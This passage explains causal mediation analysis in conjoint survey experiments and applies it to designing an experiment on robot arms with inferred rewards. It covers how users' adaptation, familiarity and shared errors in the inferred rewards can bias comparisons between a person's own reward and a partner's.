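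Statisticians call this problem mediation, and try to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate change. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) study it in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, using surveys about candidates for mayor. Learning a candidate's race may change a voter's choice directly, or by changing the voter's guess about the candidate's party. One experiment can vary race alone, and another can vary race and party independently. The difference between the effects of race in the two experiments is not necessarily the part that passes through party.

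That subtraction can mislead if the treatment's effect depends on the intermediate variable. Suppose half of all users adapt to the robot, whichever reward it uses. A new reward adds 1.0 point for people who haven't adapted and 1.6 for people who have, so its average effect is 1.3. A second experiment keeps sessions too short for anyone to adapt and finds an effect of 1.0. Subtracting gives 0.3 points, which could be mistaken for an effect the new reward has by making people adapt, even though it didn't cause anyone to adapt.

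According to Aklin and colleagues, the parallel design of Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) measures the intermediate variable in one experiment and randomizes it in another. Comparing the two gives the indirect effect only if treatment and intermediate variable don't interact for any participant. Aklin and colleagues replace the comparison with a survey in which separate respondents guess each candidate's party. Their method can allow for interactions, but it still relies on the standard assumptions of mediation analysis, which random assignment doesn't guarantee.

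In their own experiment, race had a strong indirect effect through beliefs about party, while political experience had a large direct effect and only a small indirect one. The simple subtraction did not always match the indirect effect. In *Challenges in Statistics*, Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) list mediation among a dozen open challenges in causal inference and note that the assumptions needed to identify causes from data are inherently untestable.

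Researchers can't assign a person's degree of adaptation the way they can assign a candidate's party on a survey form, but they can assign a week with a particular arm. The practice experiment therefore addresses the narrower question of how much that week changes people's preference between two rewards. Because the week is randomly assigned, researchers can estimate this effect without measuring adaptation. As with any randomly assigned experience, the ratings must include people who quit, especially since those assigned a partner's reward may quit more often.

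### Changes that affect both groups

The experiment can't detect a general rise in approval. A week with any robot arm might make everyone less worried about coffee near laptops. If both groups then rate both arms a point higher, the differences in the table and the estimates of o and f don't change.

The own-reward effect can also change if people's wishes shift whichever arm they practice with. For example, someone might first want the cup to stay 35 centimeters from the laptop but, after a week with either arm, be content with 15, the distance their partner prefers. They would no longer favor their own reward, even though the algorithm inferred their original preference correctly. To detect such a change, researchers could add a group that doesn't practice and a group that practices with a third person's reward. If people who don't practice prefer their own reward by 1.7 points and those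 who practice with a third person's reward prefer their own by 1.0, a week with an unrelated arm has reduced the preference by 0.7 points.

The group that practices with a third person's reward also tests the calculation's assumption that familiarity adds the same amount to both rewards. Suppose ownership adds 0.6 points to a person's preference for their own reward, while practice adds 1.2 points to their own reward and only 0.4 to a partner's. The two main groups would still show preferences of 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, exactly as before, and the researchers would overestimate o at 1.0. The third group, which practiced with neither of these rewards, would show a preference of 0.6. However, with three groups and the same standard deviation of 2, detecting the gap between 0.6 and 1.0 with 80% power would take about 300 people per group.

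Errors that all the inferred rewards share are harder to find. If the algorithm has no feature for phones, every arm will carry coffee over them, and people can strongly prefer their own reward to their partner's even though both are wrong. Showing a phone on the table won't reveal the error if both arms treat it the same way and raters only say which they like better. Researchers need to include a reward that makes the arm behave differently, such as a copy of the person's own reward with phone avoidance added. If people prefer the copy, their own inferred reward was incorrect.
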